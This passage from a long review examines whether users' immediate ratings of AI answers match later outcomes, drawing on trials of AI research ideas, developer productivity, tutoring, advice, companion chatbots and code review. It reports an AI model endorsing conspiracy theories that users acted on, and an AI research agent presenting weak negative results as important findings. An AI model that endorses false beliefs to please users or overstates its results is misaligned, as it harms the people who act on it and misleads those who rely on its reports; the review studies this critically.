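The exception in the table matters more for the argument about delayed ratings. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average. Some had cancelled subscriptions, confronted people or ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The method also contributes to this result, because the classifier identified adopted beliefs partly by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and grateful users tend to give positive ratings.

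Still, these users had every opportunity to change their minds after acting on the answer, and they did not. The estate agent lowered her rating because a colleague corrected her. Someone who ends a friendship over an imagined plot may never be corrected, and may take the former friend's anger as further proof. Such a person's second rating, two days later, would probably be as high as the first.

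## Do highly rated outputs and sessions lead to good results?

People who never learn how an answer turned out can't correct their first rating of it. Some researchers have therefore measured results directly, including programmers' working time, exam marks, people's well-being and the outcomes of experiments based on a model's ideas. The early ratings and later measurements often cover different things, so a gap between them doesn't always mean the rating was wrong.

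### Research ideas after the experiments

The match is closest in the trial of research ideas used earlier as the example of a human baseline. In 2024, Si and colleagues had 79 researchers score ideas from AI and from 49 people. After experiments based on these ideas, 58 reviewers filled in a similar form about the resulting papers and code. In the table, the AI ideas' lead is their average score minus the average for human ideas.

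| Measure | AI ideas' lead before | AI ideas' lead after | Change in AI ideas' score | Change in human ideas' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.87 | −0.17 | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | +1.25 | −0.59 | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | +1.17 | −0.66 | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | +0.79 | −0.56 | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The fairest comparison is of the reviewers' judgments of effectiveness, because the later reviewers could see how well each method had worked, while the first reviewers had to predict it.

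When each idea counts as one data point, the AI ideas' early lead is statistically significant on all four measures, and so is the loss of that lead. Their later deficit isn't significant on any measure. Si and colleagues also treated each of the 181 later reviews as a separate data point, and the human ideas then scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But four or five people reviewed each project, so one failed project counts four or five times. The evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead is therefore stronger than the evidence that the human ideas were better.

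Si and colleagues explain that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the differences in quality between ideas, which makes an effect easier to detect. This works only if early and late scores are closely related. If both have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the change is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

This is smaller than σ only when ρ is above 0.5, and Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations. The 1.83-point swing in effectiveness, from a lead to a deficit, is therefore probably significant because it is large. The AI ideas' early lead makes up nearly two-thirds of that swing.

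The weak correlations also mean that the early scores would have been little help in picking the best AI ideas to fund. Among the AI ideas, those that had most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the later reviewers somewhat less. Chance could explain much of this, since there were only 24 AI ideas and the reviewers often disagreed.

Since all the proposals were in one style, the way the AI ideas were selected may explain their early lead better than polish does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas for each of seven topics. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 per topic, or 5%, which the same model then ranked by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues chose it for the ranking because, of the models they tried, it was best at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, which it did 71.4% of the time. One of the researchers selected a second group of AI ideas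 by hand.

Each human contributor submitted one idea, while the AI ideas were the ones that looked most promising on paper out of about 200. Selecting ideas this way favours good ones, but also ones whose faults don't show in a proposal. This could inflate early ratings even if every proposal were equally fluent.

"Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" was one of the six AI ideas whose planned human evaluation was dropped. An early reviewer had thought that ratings by native speakers could be a major contribution, so part of the early score was for a study that was never run. A later reviewer listed the lack of these ratings as a weakness.

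The later scores have problems too. Carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is, yet the AI ideas lost about a point for novelty while the human ideas lost almost nothing. Disappointing results may have made reviewers less generous about everything else. The people who carried out AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas. This may have weakened the papers, or the researchers may have stopped sooner because the ideas weren't working. Reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the original idea.

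The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and they came from a model released in 2024. A current model might propose better ones, but reviewers would still have to predict the results without seeing them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing the version that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text rated the rewrite higher in 10 pairs. Those ratings may have been correct, since nobody tested the rewrites, but they suggest that a text-only evaluation gives an idea little credit for having held up in an experiment.

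### How fast developers thought they were

Users can also misjudge a whole working session. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source (public code) projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

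The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The developers thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight. Even at the lower end, the developers would have overestimated the time saved by more than 20 percentage points.

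The developers estimated the same quantity that the researchers measured, so the two figures are directly comparable. However, they gave their estimate at the end of the study, after they had used the AI's code, finished their tasks and recorded how long each one took, so it wasn't an immediate rating. Even then, it was still close to the 24% saving they had forecast.

A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never learns how long the same task would have taken without it. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, which they could have seen only by comparing many tasks done with AI to many done without it.

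The developers in the trial were rather critical of the AI's code itself, although the trial is often cited as proof that people overrate AI output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

A developer can judge every suggestion correctly and still lose time. Suppose that requesting and checking a suggestion takes 5 minutes and that a usable one saves 10 minutes of typing (both times are invented). If 44% are usable, the average suggestion takes 5 minutes and saves only 4.4. Developers may remember the time they saved better than the time they spent on rejected suggestions. Some also told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time. The trial didn't test either explanation.

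The slowdown may no longer hold. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It included newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer pieces of work by themselves.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
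| Second study, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a gain in speed, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but a person twenty. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is likely to be larger. A cut in pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour may also have discouraged developers from taking part.

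METR's update doesn't compare these times with what developers believed, so it can't show whether developers have become better judges of their own speed. If the estimated 18% saving is accurate, a returning developer who still believed the tools saved 20% would now be about right, even without having become a better judge, because the tools have improved.

A developer's impression of an AI tool can also be accurate about their own work but too favourable about its effect on the team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. The developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes at their companies may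 have contributed. If the pattern is real, colleagues and later users face problems that the developer doesn't see when rating the tool at the end of the day.

### What students thought they had learned

In education, a test can show whether a session that felt useful taught anything. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and others with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

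| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version with hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor version overestimated how well they had done in it. The students were judging how well they had learned the material the exam tested, so their impressions can be compared with their results, as in the experiment with the smooth lecturer.

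However, the students were wrong about themselves, not about the quality of any one answer. A clear and correct solution to an equation may deserve five out of five from someone who needs the solution, but it teaches very little to a student who copies it. How useful it turns out to be depends on whether the student wanted to finish the exercise or pass the exam, and a single rating can't cover both.

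The practice scores would also have misled anyone who took them as a measure of learning. They were objective marks for completed work, which makes them an outcome-aware measure as defined here, yet they rose sharply in the group that later did worst. Replacing opinions with results helps only if the results measure the outcome of interest, which in this case was learning.

### Advice that people followed

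Most ratings of personal advice come from people who haven't tried it. *When AI Gives Advice* describes two studies in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness, but they could only judge how effective it sounded.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 adults in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with the model given one of eight sets of instructions. A randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. Straight after the conversation, participants rated the advice on several points, including how valuable it was and whether they intended to follow it. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them answered questions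 about what had happened since.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice.

Of the ratings given on the first day, people's intention to follow the advice best predicted whether they followed it. They also followed surprising advice somewhat more often. Ratings of the advice's value did not improve the prediction, but this is weak evidence that they were uninformative. People who find advice valuable usually intend to follow it, so the value rating can add little once the analysis includes intention.

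Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining answers to ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and depression. The table shows the scores of people who had discussed a personal problem, relative to the hobby group.

| Time of measurement | Difference in well-being | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to +0.04 |

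On this measure, the advice did worse at the end of the chat, but the disadvantage was gone within three weeks. Talking about a difficult marriage or a bad job probably feels worse than talking about gardening. A company that asked users how they felt only at the end of the chat would have seen only the disadvantage. This is the opposite of the pattern that Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest.

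Participants also rated, at a later point, whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. The difference was almost identical in the hobby group (1.00 and 0.98 points). People who followed advice of either kind also improved more in well-being than those who didn't. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. Users who acted on an answer could therefore rate it highly later even if it made no difference.

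This trial doesn't show that people overrated the advice. They rated its value on the first day, while the later questionnaires measured their general well-being. Advice on how to ask for a pay rise can be sound and still have no effect on anxiety or depression within three weeks. The trial found that advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies, but it can't show whether either had any effect, because everyone talked to a chatbot.

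### A friendly chatbot over four weeks

A single conversation can't show how ratings change as people get used to a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues call these versions relationship-seeking and the colder ones relationship-avoiding.

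They made these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the numbers by which the model represents text internally:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the original internal representation, *v* is the direction that corresponds to friendliness, and λ sets the dose, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the friendliest. At λ = 0, the model behaves normally. In a separate test with 297 people, the coherence of the answers hardly changed with the dose. The experiment therefore varied one surface quality, friendliness of tone, while leaving another, coherence, almost constant.

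After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. They rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences "systematically overestimate people's long-term approval" of relationship-seeking behaviour, particularly of how engaging it is. This conclusion is close to the claim about immediate ratings, and its data are far stronger than those of Gebreegziabher and colleagues.

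The friendlier versions lost 0.17 points per session and the colder ones gained 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, that makes

$$19 \times 0.17 \approx 3.2 \qquad\qquad 19 \times 0.19 \approx 3.6$$

Judged against the ratings after four weeks, the first ratings were about 3 points too high for the friendlier versions and between 3 and 4 points too low for the colder ones. More than half of the drop in the friendlier versions' lead came from people rating the colder ones higher over time. A test based on first conversations would have exaggerated the advantage of friendliness, but it would still have picked the version that people found more engaging at the end.

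Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how helpful the chatbot was. Over the month, the friendlier versions scored only 0.2 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance and that didn't change over time. Participants seem to have enjoyed the friendly tone without mistaking it for usefulness. This is evidence against a strong halo effect, at least for ratings of helpfulness.

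| Friendlier versions compared with colder ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The friendlier versions improved people's mood after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month. They had no detectable effect on combined measures of emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The confidence interval for emotional health extends only 0.05 standard deviations either side of zero, so the trial rules out all but a very small average benefit.

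*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that people were happier after talking to a chatbot than after writing a journal entry on the same topic. The difference was largest for unhappy topics such as guilt and depression. Participants talked to the chatbot for about five minutes per topic but wrote for only one, so the extra time may have contributed. Even if the chatbot did cause the difference, the findings of Kirk and colleagues are a reason not to treat a better mood right after a chat as a lasting benefit.

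The null result for health doesn't prove the early ratings wrong. "Engaging" and "likeable" accurately described how the chatbot felt to use. But such ratings don't measure benefit, and a developer who trains a model to maximise them is in effect treating them as if they did.

In the same trial, Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss British politics. At the first session, people rated the emotional conversations 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging. After four weeks, the emotional health of the people who had these conversations was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, than that of the people who had discussed politics. Unlike in the comparison of tone, the option that people liked better at first had the worse result.

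The emotional conversations may not have done any harm. The people who had them ended the month in about the same emotional health as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, though people were not randomly assigned to these two groups. Averaged over the month, participants rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones. Like the health questionnaires, the immediate helpfulness ratings therefore showed no advantage for the emotional conversations, whereas the first likeability ratings did.

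Counting how often users return would not have shown the lack of benefit either. People who talked to the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship afterwards, though they found the chatbot less engaging. Over the month, 23% of participants across all versions came to like their chatbot less but felt increasingly sad when conversations ended.

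## When are immediate ratings accurate or too low?

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people first rated the colder chatbots 3 to 4 points lower than they did at the end, so first ratings can err in either direction. Many of the studies that found inflated ratings used models that were wrong about half the time, so raters had many errors to miss. The same raters could underrate a more accurate model, because as accuracy rises they go from approving more answers than are correct to approving fewer.

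### Arena voters and experts

If surface qualities misled ordinary voters but not experts, the two groups should often choose different answers. The 2024 paper that introduced Chatbot Arena found that votes agreed with expert judgement, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). Companies have since replaced the models it covered. *BigCodeArena* (2025) reports a newer check on a programming arena that runs the code the models write. The researchers picked 470 of about 4,700 conversations at random and asked two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, to cast new votes. The programmers ran all the code and tried out the results, with up to 10 minutes for each comparison.

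| Who is compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and the voters | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Second expert and the voters | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

Kappa corrects the observed agreement, $p_o$, for the agreement that chance alone would produce, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance would produce about 50% agreement here, so an agreement of 80.4% becomes 0.304/0.5, or 0.61, after correcting for chance. The experts agreed with the voters about as often as with each other, which gives little reason to think the voters were worse judges.

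However, the experts stated preferences rather than counting errors, so both groups could have rewarded the same surface quality. Voters on this site could also see the code run. Someone who asks an arena for a Lisbon itinerary cannot test the answer this way, so agreement with experts might be lower for such requests.

The evidence is less direct for questions with objectively correct answers. In the repaired version of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, training on Arena votes made the model much more accurate. This suggests that the votes contained some information about which answers were right, or at least which arguments were sound.

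Ratings can also differ from benchmark results without either being wrong. In *When AI Gives Advice*, GPT-5 was newer and had better general benchmark results than GPT-4o, but raters who didn't know the source of the advice scored GPT-4o's slightly higher on almost every quality. Tests of mathematics and reasoning don't measure how well a model advises someone who struggles with self-discipline.

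### The same text under an AI label

Arena visitors know that language models wrote both answers, so a general distrust of AI should affect both equally. Such distrust matters more when people compare a chatbot with a person. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by either a language model or a human. About half saw the advice labeled as AI-written and the rest saw it labeled as human-written, regardless of who wrote it.

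Participants gave advice an average overall quality rating of 3.60 when it was labeled as AI and 3.91 when it was labeled as human, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations (99% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42). The writing seems to have mattered more than the label, since participants rated the model's advice 0.68 standard deviations above the human advice for cognitive empathy, the sense that the writer understood the person's situation.

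Since the text was the same under both labels, at least one of the two ratings must be off, but the comparison can't show which. People may underrate AI advice, or they may give extra credit to a human author. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) is named for the second possibility. In its experiment, people chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time, and adding labels shifted their choices. Language models acting as judges chose AI passages only 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct, so replacing human raters with a model would not remove the problem.

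A lower rating for labelled text can also be reasonable. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested AI labels on a representative sample of adults in the United Kingdom. Participants judged an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, though the label had little effect on anything else. A reader who knows that language models invent facts has some reason to doubt an article they can't check.

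Not every experiment finds a penalty for an AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and randomly named a human author, an AI author or none. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether people would recommend the story. But an experiment with about 85 people per label would detect a difference of 0.26 standard deviations only about 40% of the time, so this doesn't contradict the result for advice. People with a favourable attitude to AI were more willing to recommend stories with an AI label, so the penalty may shrink or even reverse among people who like using chatbots.

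A suspicion that AI wrote a text seems to do less harm to its ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice*, raters saw no labels and ranked the models' replies above the human ones. When the researchers asked them afterwards, they flagged the models' replies as AI-written far more often than the human ones.

### Reviewers who are stricter than the tests

Experts can reject work that passes an automatic test. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check each proposed fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes by AI models, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a fix, and they couldn't run the tests, so their verdicts come close to immediate ratings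 by experts.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest rate that good fixes could achieve and divides every model's approval rate by it, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate in the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points before it.

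The adjustment follows from the approval formula, p = a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F, if reviewers never approve a bad fix. With F = 0, the share of good fixes is

$$a = \frac{p}{1-M}$$

and M is 0.32, the share of accepted human fixes that the maintainers turned down. If they also approved some bad fixes, the adjusted scores would be too high. The calculation assumes as well that they turn down good AI fixes as often as good human ones.

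The clearest sign that some ratings were too low is that maintainers rejected human fixes the projects had already accepted. But the maintainers thought the human fixes were on average about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of these rejections were probably over small points.

Most of the 24-point gap has a different explanation. The maintainers often objected that a fix was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. In other cases they judged that a fix didn't solve the problem or broke other code. If they were right, the tests were too lenient. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write a test to confirm one specific change, and such a test may reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed fixes that the tests had rejected for 27 problems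 and found a valid fix for only one problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers accept more readily.

Researchers who have spent months on a question should be especially hard to impress with a weak answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and \$3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

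| Authors' scores | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores mean a clear rejection, which the papers probably deserved. The agent had sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections. The agent tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in similar ways. However, the authors who rated the papers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question, so they might have scored even a better paper too low.

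This study can't show that experts with enough time avoid being misled by polished writing, because neither paper was very polished. The authors found both dense and hard to follow.

### Ratings that follow the sales pitch

What people hear about a model before using it can raise or lower their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Each person first read a web page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they were going to use, a third about a weaker model from the same family, and a third about a stronger one, such as GPT-5 before using GPT-3.5.

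Everyone spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks with the chatbot. They tried to recreate a given picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny meanings for sets of letters such as "CRTW". The best entry in each task earned \$10. The table shows what people expected after reading the page but before using the chatbot.

| The page described | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
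|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A weaker model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

After the tasks, people who had read about a stronger model than the one they were using lowered their ratings, and people who had read about a weaker one raised theirs. The gap narrowed, but the first group still gave higher ratings, even though it had used weaker models overall. Of the 54 people in that group, 36 used the weakest model in its family and 18 the middle one. Of the 54 in the other group, 36 used the strongest and 18 the middle one. Morabito and colleagues don't give the exact size of the remaining gap in their main results.

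GPT-5 scored the quality of people's finished work from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. These scores showed the opposite pattern, because each step up in the model's real strength raised them by 0.44 standard deviations, while the web page made no clear difference (p = 0.276). The researchers had ordered the models by public rankings, so this also suggests that the rankings reflect real differences in quality, at least between models a generation apart.

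Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. Each number in the table is how many standard deviations the change in rating rises when the factor on the left rises by one.

| Factor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the chatbot met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
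| Growth in the person's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Four of the six figures are statistically significant, but the two for quality are not. Still, the study's title overstates the result. A person's judgment of whether a chatbot met their expectations is itself an opinion about the chatbot, so we would expect it to match another opinion they gave in the same session.

The quality scores were also unreliable. They had a correlation of only 0.30 with scores from human raters, although the human raters agreed with each other no better. Noise of this kind hides real relationships:

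$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If the reliability was 0.3, a true correlation of 0.40 between the quality of the work and the intelligence rating would appear as about 0.22. With 162 people, the 95% interval around the observed correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.04 to 0.26. This range includes 0.22, so a moderate link remains possible.

The effect of the web page itself does not depend on these scores. It shows an error, unrelated to fluency, that can raise or lower ratings, because the same chatbot can be overrated after a glowing launch and underrated by people who think of it as last year's model. Blind voting on an arena prevents most of this error if voters don't recognise a model by its style, but people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT or Claude usually know which product they are rating.

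Expectations also rise as models in general improve, and blind voting does not prevent that. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would score 78% against a typical model from May 2023. But visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Anyone who looked only at this rejection rate would have concluded that the models hadn't improved.

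The same voters became harsher over time, so the change was not just due to a different mix of voters. Among about 24,500 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. So if voters judged these models fairly in 2023, those voting in 2024 were underrating them.

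### Asking about now and later

If asked only which reply is better, a rater may prefer pleasant advice while knowing it won't help. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) asked about preference and helpfulness separately. They had retrained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, to comfort some people, challenge others and give practical help to the rest. The original model mostly reassured everyone.

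In the second experiment, 159 people with experience giving advice compared replies from the original model and three retrained versions, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They ranked the replies first by what the person seeking advice would want now, then by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting. The table shows how often the most fully retrained version ranked above the original.

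| Question | Ranked above the original | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the person would want now | 49.5% | 45.8% to 53.3% |
| What would help in the longer term | 56.3% | 52.4% to 60.1% |

The difference of 6.8 points is statistically significant (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0), so raters can distinguish immediate appeal from expected benefit when asked. A company that asked only the first question would have concluded that the retraining had not helped.

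The wording may have contributed to this result, because "even if it is less comforting" hints that the better answer could be uncomfortable. The raters also judged the retrained version slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. They were judging advice on strangers' problems, and Kumar and colleagues did not measure what happened to anyone who received it. When raters rank replies by longer-term help, they are still making a prediction just after reading them.

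The two questions don't always produce different rankings. In an earlier experiment with 178 raters, Kumar and colleagues tested versions trained to imitate advice from Reddit. These versions were often cynical or encouraged bad decisions, and raters ranked them above the original only about a quarter of the time on either question. Asking about the longer term seems to matter mainly when the replies are similar in quality but differ in how comforting they are.

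*When AI Gives Advice* asked raters a similar pair of questions and found that the models' lead over popular Reddit replies grew when raters imagined someone following the advice for several months. If people had preferred the models' replies only for their immediate appeal, the lead should have shrunk. In a smaller follow-up with 49 raters, Reddit replies that a language model had improved ranked first for overall quality, but GPT-4o's replies, improved in the same way, ranked first for long-term benefit.

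### A well-liked app that seemed to help

A trial can show whether a system that people like also helps them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either six weeks of access to an app called Flourish or a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks with students about how they feel and suggests exercises, such as keeping a journal or complimenting a friend.

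The students seem to have liked the app. The researchers asked them to use it twice a week, and they used it on three and a half days a week on average. In open comments at the end, 58% mentioned without prompting that it had improved their well-being. The questionnaire results were mostly consistent with these comments. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher for positive mood than those without it. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience improved relative to the other group. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

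This is weaker support for immediate ratings than it looks. The researchers did not ask students to rate individual replies, so their approval is inferred from usage and later comments. Students also reported their own outcomes, and those with the app knew that others were still waiting for it. The p-values for the improvements over time lie between 0.013 and 0.040, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third owns shares in it, although researchers without such ties collected the data.

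Ratings can also correctly show that there is no benefit, as the helpfulness ratings of the friendlier chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### What decides the direction

An immediate rating can be accurate when the rater can check the answer immediately. Voters on the programming arena could see the code run, and they agreed with the experts. When there is little to check, raters' opinions can depend more on their expectations. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the web page affected people's behaviour most in the task with invented meanings for letters, which has no right answer. But that task always came last, so the effect may have grown with time instead.

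Raters' expertise and time affect whether they more often reject correct work or approve incorrect work. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human fixes that projects had accepted. If, hypothetically, they also approved a tenth of the bad fixes, their ratings would be too low for any model that gets more than about 24% of its fixes right. The hurried readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. If they also rejected a tenth of the correct ones, their ratings would be too high for any model below about 87% accuracy.

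When the result comes much later, whether an early rating is too high or too low seems to depend on whether the pleasant or the unpleasant part comes first. The rating is likely to be too high for a chatbot that gives a student the answers before an exam, and too low for a conversation about a painful problem, like those in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. The traveller in Lisbon could make either mistake, by overrating a relaxed plan that turns out to be dull or underrating a plan with an early start that turns out to be worth it.

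Training a model on similar ratings should raise its later ratings, because it removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. It is less clear how much of a model's pleasing manner comes from ratings. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to classify how successive versions of Olmo-3-7B replied to the same personal problems. Supportive, reassuring replies made up 26.9% of the total before the model had any training as an assistant, 70.2% after it had learned from example answers, and 78.2% after training on preferences between answers. Most of the increase came before the preference training, so raters' taste for comfort may explain only a small part of it. The versions also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of each step.

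## Is a rating given after the outcome a better one?

Kumar and colleagues' raters had to guess which advice would help someone most in the longer term. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating of advice usually includes such a guess. A traveller who rates an itinerary five out of five at the end of a chat is partly predicting how the trip will go, and much of that prediction is based on what the chatbot has just said. A model can therefore get a higher rating by making the traveller more optimistic, even if the trip gets no better.

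Liang and colleagues propose showing raters the outcome before they rate. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the outcome during training, so the chatbot can learn from bad outcomes without users having to experience them.

Unlike the rater in Lang and colleagues' log-file example, a traveller may see everything the chatbot did and still not know the result.

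### The forecast inside a rating

The argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *s* stand for the facts that matter after the conversation, such as whether the museum is open. Let *z* be the user's state of mind, and let *U(s, z)* be how well things go for a user who acts on that state of mind when the facts are *s*. The foresight value is the average of *U* under the user's own beliefs, *b*:

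$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, U(s,z)$$

The hindsight value uses probabilities, *P*, from a separate model of the world that has not read the chatbot's answer:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\, U(s,z)$$

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what the user does. A chatbot can still persuade the traveller to go to the museum, but its wording no longer affects the estimate of whether the museum is open.

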